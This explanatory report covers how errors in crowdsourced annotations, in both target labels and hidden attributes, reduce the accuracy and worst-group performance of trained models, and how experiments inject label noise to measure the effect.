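# How the quality of crowdsourced annotations affects the accuracy of trained models

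## Labels, hidden attributes and the people who supply them

Crowdsourced annotation is the practice of dividing a large labelling job into small tasks and paying many people to do them online. Much of machine learning depends on it. To build a model that reads handwritten digits, for example, researchers don't write rules describing the shape of each digit. They collect a training set of thousands of images, each labelled with the correct digit, and let an algorithm adjust the model (a mathematical function with many tunable numbers) until its answers match the labels. They then measure accuracy, the share of answers the model gets right, on a test set of examples that were not used in training. Wrong annotations in the training set push the model towards wrong answers, and this report examines how much they reduce test accuracy.

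A crowdworker is someone who does such tasks through an online platform, usually without expert training in the subject. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, trace crowdsourcing back to the nineteenth century, when hundreds of readers collected words for the Oxford English Dictionary. The internet allowed crowdsourcing on a much larger scale. ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, contains about 14 million annotations from about 25,000 workers on the platform Amazon Mechanical Turk.

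### How a crowdsourced task works

On Mechanical Turk, a customer, called a "requester", wrote a small, self-contained task with instructions, a price and a time limit. Workers browsed the tasks they qualified for, accepted one and worked against a visible timer. If time ran out, the task was offered to others again. The requester had 30 days to approve the answer and pay for it, or to reject it as wrong, and Amazon took no part in that decision, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*. Workers earned a few cents at a time, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. People paid by the task earn more per hour by working faster, and that pressure causes some of the errors described below. Amazon shut the platform permanently on 30 September 2026, as Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirm, but the same kind of work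 continues elsewhere.

Requesters differ in how strictly they screen annotators. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a text-labelling task on the platform Prolific that was open only to workers who lived in the US or UK, spoke English as a first language, had some college education and had an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier work. The researchers paid $12 an hour and used test questions with known answers to check that workers understood the labels. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies build language models, quotes a less strict approach used by Bai and colleagues in 2022. They picked workers who did many tasks and had a high platform rating, but did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality.

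The makeup of an annotation workforce depends on where a project recruits. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026) cites earlier research which found that 54% of Mechanical Turk workers were between 21 and 35 and that 55% had no bachelor's degree. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) cites a 2018 study by Difallah and colleagues that put 75% of Mechanical Turk workers in the US and 16% in India. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of AI systems that operate computers, recruited its annotators through a commercial vendor that looked for people with degrees, and 56% of them were in India and 24% in Nigeria. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes a wider pattern in which technology companies in rich countries send the work to poorer ones, where most workers are nominally independent and badly paid.

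Because any one worker may be wrong, requesters usually collect several answers per item and combine them. The simplest rule is a majority vote. If three workers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Some methods also estimate how reliable each worker is. The classic one, which Dawid and Skene proposed in the late 1970s, gives every worker a "confusion matrix", a table of the probability that the worker answers 9, say, when the truth is 6. It too assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, workers err independently of each other. Much depends on this assumption, and it often fails.

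### Why annotations go wrong

Some errors come from carelessness. In *Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (2018), crowdworkers marked up phrases in companies' privacy policies, and their most common mistake was failing to mark something they should have. The researchers counted 117 such omissions and suspected that tiredness or the incentive to finish quickly caused them. In 11 cases, the crowd's majority was right and the expert "ground truth" was wrong.

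Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They use "error" only for cases where the annotator did not follow the instructions. Their interviewees attributed these errors mostly to honest mistakes, caused by fatigue or by shortcuts such as judging the mood of a text from a few keywords.

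Other mistakes begin with the requester. When instructions leave the answer open, even careful workers will disagree. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) describes a task on recognising dogs in pictures, where workers had to decide whether cartoon dogs and robot dogs counted. Accuracy on these cases rose sharply once the instructions included examples of them. Examples helped much less with wolves and foxes, because workers need some knowledge of the animals to tell them from dogs. Better instructions can supply missing information more easily than missing expertise.

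Harvey and colleagues distinguish unclear instructions from impossibility, where the item does not contain enough information to settle the answer. They also list subjectivity, where the answer depends on the annotator's values, and identity, where the problem is who answered. For example, a project that wants human preferences gets nothing useful from a worker who hands the question to a chatbot. These problems need different remedies. Managers often blame low agreement on bad workers and refuse to pay them, which does not help when the instructions are vague or the items are impossible to label.

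Readers of a published study can rarely tell which of these problems it had. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. For nine in ten tasks, the researchers reported where the annotators came from. They mentioned training for only 18.7% of tasks and released their guidelines for only 34.1%. Some steps may have taken place without being reported, so these figures measure reporting rather than the quality of the work.

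### A 6 that looks like a 9

A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9. If three crowdworkers are asked to name the digit, they will all answer 9, and the majority vote will be unanimous but wrong. The original digit is impossible to determine from the image alone, so using more workers or better ones will not help.

The digit is the target label, the answer the model must learn to predict. Suppose a training set has 4,000 images, 400 of each digit, and a tenth of the images of each digit, chosen at random, are upside down. Workers who see only the images will mislabel the 40 rotated 6s and the 40 rotated 9s. If they get everything else right, 80 of the 4,000 labels are wrong. The noise rate, the share of annotations that are wrong, is then 2%.

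Annotators can also be asked about something other than the label. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) showed Mechanical Turk workers an image with its correct label and asked: "What transformation do you think happened to the image?" The workers inferred the transformation from the mismatch between the two. For an image that looked like a 9 but was labeled 6, one wrote that the image was rotated by 180 degrees. The rotation is a hidden attribute, a property that affects how the image relates to the label but is not given to the model as input. Srivastava and colleagues call it an "unmeasured variable", while other papers use the term "spurious attribute".

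At test time, the model predicts the digit from the pixels alone. The hidden attribute is used only in training, to decide which examples get more weight. Workers could not usefully supply it at test time, because they inferred the rotation from the label, which is then unknown, and a guess from the pixels alone would give the model no new information.

Errors in labels and errors in hidden attributes harm training differently. If a worker labels a rotated 6 as a 9, the algorithm learns a false answer. If a worker is told that the digit is a 6 but marks it "not transformed", the algorithm still learns the correct answer, but the trainer counts the image among the upright 6s and may give rotated digits too little weight.

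Rotation matters because its frequency can change between training and use. In the imaginary training set, 400 images look like a 9, of which 360 are upright 9s and 40 are upside-down 6s. A model that labels them all 9 is right 90% of the time, and no model could do better from the pixels alone. If every test image is upside down, as in the experiment of Srivastava and colleagues, that answer is always wrong. The link between the 9 shape and the label 9 is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but fails under other conditions. If $x$ is the image, $y$ the label and $c$ the rotation, then $p(y \mid x)$ changes between training and test, but $p(y \mid x, c)$ does not, because the image and rotation together determine the digit.

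No training method can teach a model whose only input is pixels to reliably tell an upside-down 6 from an upright 9, or an upside-down 9 from an upright 6. Most other digits are easier. An upside-down 4, for example, does not look much like any upright digit, so a model can learn to read it if training gives enough weight to the few upside-down 4s in the data.

### How a high average hides a failing group

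Ordinary training gives them little. It picks the model $\theta$ that minimises the average error on the training data,

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $\ell$, the loss, is a number that grows as the model's answer for example $i$ gets worse. Papers call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Every example counts equally, so a rare kind of example hardly moves the average.

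To see the effect of this, researchers group together all the examples that share a target label and a hidden-attribute value, so upside-down 4s are one group and upright 4s another. Waterbirds, a standard test case, has only four groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The model must classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, so the background is a good clue that sometimes misleads. Unlike the rotation of a 6, the background is visible in the image, but the model has no sign that it is a background and not part of the bird.

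A hypothetical model ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever the image contains water. The group sizes below are the real ones listed in *ExMap* (2024).

| Group | Training images | Correct answers from the background alone | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 3,498 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 100% |
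| All images | 4,795 | 4,555 | 95% |

A model that classifies birds only by their background scores 95%, but its worst-group accuracy (its lowest accuracy on any group) is zero. If half of each kind of bird stood on the "wrong" background, its overall accuracy would drop to 50%.

Real models fall between that caricature and a good classifier. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average, with groups weighted by their share of the training data, and 60.0% on its worst group. A network trained the same way to tell blond hair from dark in celebrity photographs reached 94.8% on average and 41.1% on its worst group. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images showed blond men. These gaps did not appear in training accuracy, which was at least 99.9% in every group for both networks.

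Their third dataset consists of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers used words like "never" and "nobody" unusually often when writing contradictory sentences, so a model can score well by spotting those words. Average accuracy was 82.5% and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%. This spurious correlation was a by-product of crowdsourcing and would have existed even if every label had been correct.

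Robust training is the usual remedy. It minimises the error under the worst of a set of possible test conditions; its main form is distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues studied, the algorithm works on whichever group currently has the highest average loss:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

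with $n_g$ the number of training examples in group $g$. The 56 waterbirds on land now matter as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. The catch is that the trainer has to know the group of every training example. Sagawa and colleagues knew the backgrounds because they had pasted them in. For most data, somebody has to look and write the attribute down.

### Where researchers disagree

Researchers disagree about whether errors in target labels matter much once data are plentiful. Some argue that errors are spread across many wrong labels while correct labels agree, so a model given enough examples learns the right answer, and money is better spent on more labels than on cleaning existing ones. Others reply that people do not err at random. Everyone who sees an upside-down 6 labels it a 9, so a thousand more such images would add a thousand more wrong labels.

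Researchers also disagree about whether imperfect annotations of hidden attributes are worth using. Such annotations cost money for every training example, and the people who supply them are often guessing. *Just Train Twice* (2021) tries to protect the weak groups without any group annotations on the training data. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) compares its own method with three others of that kind and with three that need the annotations. Srivastava and colleagues instead built UV-DRO, a robust training method that uses crowdworkers' loose descriptions in their own words. Which approach is better depends largely on how fast the benefit shrinks as the annotations get worse, which researchers can measure by deliberately corrupting good annotations.

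## How experiments degrade annotations on purpose

Most experiments on annotation quality start with good annotations and add errors to some of them. The images or texts and the training procedure stay the same, so any change in accuracy beyond chance variation comes from the annotations. If a researcher instead trained one model on annotations from careful annotators and another on annotations from careless ones, the two sets might differ in more than their errors, and nobody could count those errors without a correct version. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) point out a related problem in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, which is that experimenters cannot control the number or type of mistakes in public datasets with real human errors.

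The experimenter leaves the test set unchanged, because otherwise a model would lose points for right answers wherever the test labels were wrong. Gu and colleagues treat CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, as clean, although it contains some wrong labels. It has far fewer of them than experimenters usually add.

### Random and confusable flips

The simplest method is the random flip, which papers call symmetric noise. With probability $\delta$, a program replaces the true label $y$ with one of the other $K-1$ labels, each equally likely. The resulting label $\tilde{y}$ follows

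$$P(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i) = \begin{cases} 1-\delta, & j = i, \\ \dfrac{\delta}{K-1}, & j \neq i. \end{cases}$$

With ten digits and $\delta$ = 20%, 80% of the 6s keep their label and about 2.2% are relabeled as each of the nine other digits.

Some researchers draw the replacement from all $K$ labels, so a few examples get their own label back by chance. Earlier work uses both versions, according to *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020), and *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) calls them "symm-exc" (excluding the true label) and "symm-inc" (including it). *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) shows that redrawing a share $p$ of the labels this way makes a share $(K-1)p/K$ wrong. Redrawing 20% of the labels makes 18% wrong with ten classes but only 10% wrong with two. Two papers that report "20% noise"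 on a yes-or-no task can therefore differ by a factor of two in how many labels are wrong. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) avoids the problem in its "Shuffled CIFAR-10" by never drawing the true label, so the stated 10%, 30% or 50% is also the share of those labels that are wrong.

When labels are corrupted at random, chance can also make the share of wrong labels differ slightly from the chosen probability. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a model that reads a short message and picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle it. They flipped each of 2,818 training labels with a fixed probability. Probabilities of 10%, 20% and 40% produced 263, 548 and 1,103 wrong labels, or 9.3%, 19.4% and 39.1%.

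People rarely mistake a 6 for a 1, so many experiments also use confusable flips, which replace a label with the one it is most easily confused with. Researchers call this asymmetric or class-conditional noise. They describe it with a table $T$ in which $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of class $i$ ends up with label $j$, much like the confusion matrix that Dawid and Skene gave each worker. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) uses a common set of swaps. Among handwritten digits, some 2s are relabeled as 7s, 3s as 8s, 7s as 1s, 5s as 6s, and 6s as 5s. Among the CIFAR-10 photographs, some trucks are relabeled as automobiles, cats as dogs, and dogs as cats. The stated noise rate can again mislead, because only five of the ten digits ever change. If all digits are equally common, flipping 40% of the labels in those five classes makes 20% of the labels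 wrong overall.

To choose the swaps, Khan and Misri trained models on the clean labels and, for each correct option, picked the wrong option that those models rated most probable. For example, they relabeled questions about logging in as questions about passwords. They point out that this differs from a random flip in two ways: the wrong labels are concentrated on one option, and that option is plausible. Separating the two effects would require another run that swaps each label for a fixed but arbitrary one, which they did not do.

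### Making hard examples go wrong more often

With both kinds of flip, every 6 has the same chance of being mislabeled, although a smudged 6 is more likely to confuse an annotator than a neat one. To imitate this, experimenters use instance-dependent noise, in which the probability of error depends on the input $x$ as well as the true label $y$, written $P(\tilde{y} \mid x, y)$.

*Part-dependent Label Noise* (2020) gives a method for adding label errors without annotators, and *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) sets it out as pseudocode. For each image, the program draws a flip rate from a normal distribution centred on the target noise rate, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. It multiplies the pixel values by a table of random numbers to get a score for each class, discards the true class's score and turns the rest into probabilities.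 The flip rate is the chance that the program replaces the true label with a wrong one, drawn using those probabilities. Similar images tend to get similar wrong labels. But the random numbers don't reflect what people find hard, so a neat 6 is as likely to be mislabelled as a smudged one.

Gu and colleagues use models in place of annotators. They train a varied set of "rater models" on part of the data, some better than others, and use them to label the rest. Images that are hard for the models get wrong labels more often. The drawback is that training the raters uses up about half the data.

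They then compared their labels with CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Only 4.8% of the human labels were wrong, so they increased the share of wrong ones to match the rater models' error rates. They measured the distance between each image's labels and its human labels from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At an error rate of 21.7%, the distance was 0.335 for random flips, 0.320 for class-conditional flips and 0.301 for the rater models' labels. The rater models' labels were the closest at every noise level they tried, but most of the distance remained.

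Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, change the input and keep the raters fixed. They blur an image, lower its contrast or cover it with specks, then have a pool of models label the damaged copy. As the contrast drops, a dog loses the details of its fur and snout and begins to look like a black cat, while specks can close the open top of a 4 and make it look like a 9. An optional "clean start" keeps only the images that every model labelled correctly before the damage, so any later disagreement must come from the damage. The experimenter knows why each error arose, but controls the noise rate only indirectly, by setting the severity of the damage.

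### Using mistakes that people made

Where a dataset has several annotations per item, an experimenter can put real mistakes back into it. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, did this with TweetNLP, a set of 26,435 words and symbols from tweets, each labelled with its part of speech (noun, verb and so on). Seventeen experts had made the original labels, and crowdworkers later labelled the same tweets again. The researchers tried three ways of using the disagreements:

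- **Dissenting label:** pick items at random and replace the final label with one that some annotator gave instead. This imitates patchy quality control.
- **Dissenting worker:** pick one annotator at random, adopt all of that person's labels that differ from the final ones, and repeat with other annotators until the noise rate reaches the target. This keeps an individual's habitual mistakes together.
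- **Crowd majority:** use the crowd's majority vote wherever it differs from the experts' label. These are mistakes that most of the crowd shared.

Chong and colleagues built three benchmarks whose wrong labels came from crowdworkers. In TweetNLP-5, 5% of the labels are wrong, with four percentage points coming from dissenting workers and one from dissenting labels. SNLI-5 uses pairs of sentences for which five crowdworkers each judged whether the second follows from the first. Because that dataset doesn't record which worker gave which label, they replaced the dissenting-worker step by taking items on which the workers had split three to two and using the label that two had chosen. TweetNLP-M keeps every disagreement between the crowd majority and the experts, which makes 20.46% of its labels wrong.

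One test of whether such errors look real is to train models on the corrupted labels and compare the loss on wrongly labelled items with the loss on correctly labelled ones. A small gap suggests that the wrong labels are plausible. On TweetNLP the gap was 5.62 for random flips, 5.23 for class-based flips, 4.02 for dissenting labels, 3.44 for dissenting workers and 2.33 for the crowd majority. For real errors in a separate set of film reviews it was 2.67. Creating errors from annotators' disagreements requires at least two annotations per item, and the number of errors is limited by how often the annotators disagree.

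*NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) provides six flawed sets of labels and one clean set for the same 5,885 news sentences. The labels mark each name in the text and its type, such as person, place or organisation. The clean set is a corrected version of a well-known dataset, in which earlier researchers had changed 7% of the original annotations. The uncorrected original is one of the flawed sets, called "Expert".

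| Label set | Source of the labels | Noise share | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | The dataset's original annotations | 5.5% | Wrong type of name (74% of errors) |
| Crowd++ | 47 crowdworkers; the right label wherever at least one of them gave it | 15.3% | Missed name (60%) |
| Distant | Automatic look-up in databases of names | 31.3% | Missed name (65%) |
| Crowd | Majority vote of the same crowdworkers | 36.6% | Missed name (62%) |
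| Weak | Vote among 16 automatic sources, such as rules and word lists | 40.4% | Wrong type of name (36%) |
| LLM | The language model GPT-3.5, shown one worked example | 45.6% | Marked something that is not a name (45%) |

The noise share in this table is 100% minus the F1 score, not the share of wrong annotations. The F1 score is twice the number of correctly marked names divided by the sum of names marked and names in the text. By majority vote, the crowd marked 7,188 names, of which 5,352 were exactly right, while the text contained 9,685. That gives an F1 score of 63.4% and a noise share of 36.6%. The same labels have an F1 score of 92.3% when scored word by word.

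For each flawed set, Merdjanovska and colleagues also made a simulated version, with random errors that turn each type of label into each other type as often as the real errors do. The simulated sets match the real ones in their error rate per word but not per name. The simulated Crowd set, for example, has a noise share of 41.3% instead of 36.6%, so the two are not exactly comparable.

### What a shuffle does

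Flipping requires a list of possible wrong answers. Srivastava and colleagues had no such list, because their crowdworkers described the hidden attribute in their own words. They used a partial shuffle instead, picking a share $s$ of the examples at random and shuffling the annotations among them. Each description appears as often as before, but some now belong to the wrong example. They shuffled 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 75% of the annotations and compared the results with those from the unshuffled set.

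Shuffling 20% of the annotations does not make 20% of them wrong. Suppose that all of them were right to begin with and that value $k$ makes up a share $q_k$ of them. A shuffled example whose true value is $k$ receives an annotation from the shuffled pool, where $k$ also has a frequency of about $q_k$. It therefore ends up with the right value by luck with probability $q_k$. Since a share $q_k$ of the examples have value $k$, the chance that a shuffled example is still right is the sum of $q_k \times q_k$ over all values. The expected share of wrong annotations in the whole dataset is

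$$\text{noise rate} = s\left(1 - \sum_k q_k^2\right).$$

The chance that a shuffled label is still correct is the sum of the squared class frequencies. For ten equally common digits, the sum is $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$, so shuffling 20% of the labels makes $0.2 \times 0.9 = 18\%$ wrong. For an attribute split 80/10/10, the sum is $0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66$, and the same shuffle makes only $0.2 \times 0.34 = 6.8\%$ wrong. The digit experiment of Srivastava and colleagues had a split close to this, with about 80% of the training images unaltered, 10% rotated and 10% partly covered.

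| Share shuffled | Wrong, ten equally common digits | Wrong, attribute split 80/10/10 | "Rotated" annotations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 3.4% | 91% |
| 20% | 18% | 6.8% | 82% |
| 50% | 45% | 17% | 55% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 25.5% | 32.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 34% | 10% |

The percentage shuffled in one experiment is therefore not comparable with the noise rate in another until someone converts it. The noise rate alone is not enough either, because the errors fall mostly on the rare values that robust training needs. A 20% shuffle leaves 96% of the "unaltered" annotations right but only 82% of the "rotated" ones, as given in the last column, which equals $(1-s) + s q_k$ with $q_k$ = 10%.

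Shuffling all the annotations in the 80/10/10 case makes only 34% of them wrong, but they no longer carry any information about the images. Only 10% of the images marked "rotated" are rotated, the same share as in the whole dataset. The full shuffle is a useful control because it removes this information without changing the training method or the format and frequencies of the annotations. If accuracy stays high, the benefit came from something other than the content of the annotations. Srivastava and colleagues found that accuracy dropped to 42%, about the level of ordinary training.

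In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained image models on the human votes in CIFAR-10H, which show how often people disagreed about each picture, and reached 87% accuracy. As a control, they shuffled the sets of votes among the pictures, which kept the overall amount of disagreement the same. Accuracy fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

A single shuffle can produce an unusually high or low score by chance, so some researchers repeat it. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), a classifier of brain-activity recordings scored 0.793 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The researchers shuffled the labels 100 times, swapping them only among recordings of the same patient, and retrained the classifier each time. The average score was 0.502, and no shuffle reached 0.793. On a second task, which concerned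 dementia, the classifier scored 0.670 with the original labels and averaged 0.517 with shuffled ones. The shuffled scores on this task varied so much that nearly one in ten would match the original score by chance, so the result did not show that the classifier had learned anything from the labels.

### Why rare attributes suffer most

Suppose that 5% of 10,000 examples have some attribute and a program flips 5% of the yes-or-no annotations that record it. Of the 500 examples that have the attribute, 25 lose their mark and 475 keep it. Of the 9,500 that don't have it, 475 gain a mark. There are now 950 marked examples, and half of them are wrong, although 95% of all the annotations are still right. In general, if the attribute has frequency $q$ and the flip rate is $\delta$, the share of marked examples that really have it is

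$$\frac{q(1-\delta)}{q(1-\delta) + (1-q)\delta},$$

which is exactly one half whenever $q = \delta$.

In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, 56 of the 1,113 training images of waterbirds have a land background. Flipping 5% of the background annotations at random would move about 3 of those 56 out of the "waterbirds on land" group and about 53 of the other 1,057 into it. Robust training that gives extra weight to this group would then give about half of that weight to waterbirds on water.

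Shuffling annotations has a different effect from flipping them, even at the same noise rate. To make 5% of the annotations wrong in the 10,000-example case, an experimenter has to shuffle about 53% of them. The marked group stays at 500 examples, and again half of them are wrong, but it contains only 250 of the examples that really have the attribute, compared with 475 in the flipped version. So two experiments with the same rare attribute and the same noise rate can give robust training very different numbers of correctly marked examples.

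Gu and colleagues trained models on two image tasks with two classes each. They kept the total number of images fixed and made one class progressively rarer. Label errors harmed the models more as the classes became more unequal.

### Choices that change the result

Experiments usually test several noise rates, and the experimenter has to decide whether to corrupt a new selection of examples at each rate. Khan and Misri gave each training example one random number and flipped its label whenever that number was below the noise rate, so every example that is wrong at 5% is also wrong at 10%. The difference between the results at two noise rates then comes from the added errors and not from a different selection of examples. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew new votes for each setting when they varied the number of votes per image from 5 to 50. All four of the training methods they compared did worse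 with 50 votes than with 25, which is unexpected if more votes give better information. The new draws may be part of the reason.

Training also involves chance. The random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, affects the order of the examples and often the model's starting point, so two runs on identical data give different models. Khan and Misri's four runs on all the clean data were within 0.1 points of each other, but two runs on a fifth of the data differed by 2.3 points. They did only one run at each noise level, so they could not tell whether the 0.2-point loss when 10% of labels were randomly flipped was real. Even five runs allow only weak conclusions. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared two methods across five seeds, and even if the same method won every time, that result had a one-in-32 chance of occurring by luck. Because they made twelve such comparisons, no single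 one could pass a strict test. Ideally, changing the seed should change both the training run and which examples are corrupted.

How researchers set up the validation set is more important. They keep this data out of training and use it to choose settings, such as when to stop. Stopping at the right time matters when some training labels are wrong, because models often learn general patterns first and fit the errors later. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports three accuracies for each model: the best at any point in training, the average over the last few rounds, and the accuracy when a validation set with label errors gives the highest score. Only the last is realistic, because the first two require looking at the test answers.

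Is a validation set with errors good enough? If its errors are random flips, it mostly is. A model with true accuracy $a$ has an expected score of

$$a(1-\delta) + (1-a)\frac{\delta}{K-1}$$

on such a set. With ten classes and 20% flips, a model that is 90% accurate scores 72.2% and one that is 80% accurate scores 64.4%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still wins. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) contains a theorem in support of small noisy validation sets, along with the observation that many CIFAR-10 experiments used 10,000 clean examples for tuning, which nobody with a real labelling problem would have.

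Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous in validation labels, because a model that has learned the pattern scores higher. In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021), one classifier scored higher than another on noisy validation labels (46.5% to 45.9%) but lower on the true ones (65.8% to 69.9%). Merdjanovska and colleagues tuned on noisy labels because a team with only flawed data would have to do the same. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) tuned on both noisy and clean validation labels. Most methods did better with clean ones, though the main findings held. *crowd-hpo* (2025) surveys experiments on crowdsourced labels and finds none that systematically tuned its settings on validation labels from the crowd.

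Finally, experimenters can tune a method's settings once or retune them at every noise rate. According to *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021), researchers most often use a single set for all noise rates and types, so it is impossible to know whether a method that lost would have won with better settings. Khan and Misri also kept their settings fixed, though they concede that the best values surely change. With fixed settings, a drop in accuracy reflects both the bad annotations and settings that no longer suit them. This matters particularly for hidden attributes, because a researcher who retuned could move back towards ordinary training when the annotations became useless, and accuracy would level off there. Srivastava and colleagues list one set of best settings for UV-DRO on the digits and mention no separate tuning for each share of shuffled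 annotations, so part of the drop they measured may be avoidable.

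## The case that label errors mostly cost extra data

The argument for buying more labels instead of cleaning the existing ones depends on a calculation, which a team can also use to work out how much extra data it needs to make up for random errors.

### Why the right answer survives

Suppose workers label photographs as "dog" or "not a dog" and get each one wrong with probability $\eta$, regardless of what it shows. At $\eta$ = 30%, about 700 of every 1,000 dog photographs are labeled "dog". A model that treats similar photographs alike has to give them all the same answer, and "dog" matches the most labels. The same is true for any $\eta$ below one half. At exactly one half the labels carry no information, and above it the model learns the wrong answer.

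Under random label flips, the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the noisy labels also makes the fewest on the true ones, so a trainer can ignore the noise. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, call this property "immunity".

With more than two classes, a model can still be accurate when most of its training labels are wrong. If 60% of the labels on handwritten digits are randomly changed to other digits, 40% of the 6s keep their label and each of the nine wrong digits gets only 6.7%. Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) note in *LiLAW* that the correct label only has to be more common than any single wrong one. When errors spread evenly over $K$ classes, that is true until the noise rate reaches $(K-1)/K$, or 90% for ten digits.

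### What the errors cost in data

The analysis of how much extra data random label errors require goes back to *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988). In its example, a customs official learns to recognise smugglers by studying travellers whose luggage colleagues have searched. The official has a list of possible rules, one of which is correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest search results. Each search gives the wrong result with probability $\eta$, independently of the others.

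The correct rule disagrees with a share $\eta$ of the results, because only the searches' own mistakes contradict it. Now take a rule that misjudges a share $d$ of travellers. It disagrees with a result when the rule is wrong and the search right, or when the rule is right and the search wrong:

$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta).$$

A rule that misjudges a fraction $d$ of travellers therefore disagrees with the search results more often than the correct rule does, by $d(1-2\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the fraction of searches that are wrong. If every search is accurate, a rule that misjudges 20% of travellers disagrees with 20% of the results and the correct rule with none. If 40% of the searches are wrong, the two rules disagree with 44% and 40% of the results, and the official needs many more travellers to be sure that the four-point gap is not due to chance.

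Telling two rates apart takes a number of examples proportional to one over the square of the gap. Opinion polls work the same way, since halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. Label errors shrink the gap by a factor of $1-2\eta$, so the official needs $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many travellers. Put the other way round, $n$ noisy labels are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n(1-2\eta)^2$$

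clean ones. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) give the rule in this form in *Scaling Laws Revisited* and credit the factor to Angluin and Laird.

| Noise rate | $1-2\eta$ | Clean labels that 1,000 noisy ones are worth | Data needed to match clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 810 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 0.8 | 640 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 360 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 160 | 6.3 times |
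| 40% | 0.2 | 40 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 10 | 100 times |

At low error rates, buying more labels is a better option than checking the existing ones. With 1,000 labels and 10% errors, another 563 labels of the same quality make the set as useful as 1,000 clean labels. Having a second worker check every label would take 1,000 more tasks and would still miss some errors. Above 30% errors, buying more labels becomes the worse option, because each further percentage point of errors requires far more extra labels than the one before.

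Subramanyam and colleagues also suggest a simpler rule, in which data with quality $Q = 1-\eta$ are worth about $Q^2$ times as much as clean data. This greatly overestimates the value of data with flipped labels. At a noise rate of 20%, 1,000 labels are worth 640 clean ones under the simpler rule and 360 under the original.

Angluin and Laird's full result is a guarantee. To be sure, with probability $1-\delta$, that the chosen rule misjudges no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of travellers, it is enough to have

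$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

examples, where $N$ is the number of rules on the list. With 1,000 rules, $\varepsilon$ = 20% and $\delta$ = 2%, that comes to 1,599 travellers at a noise rate of 20% and 14,391 at 40%. With perfect searches 55 travellers are enough, because the official can strike out a rule the first time a result contradicts it. So the formula gives a good idea of how the cost grows with the noise rate, but a poor one of the step from perfect labels to slightly flawed ones.

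The guarantee is also hard to apply in practice, because finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take impractically long, as Angluin and Laird showed for the general case. Neural networks also aren't trained that way.

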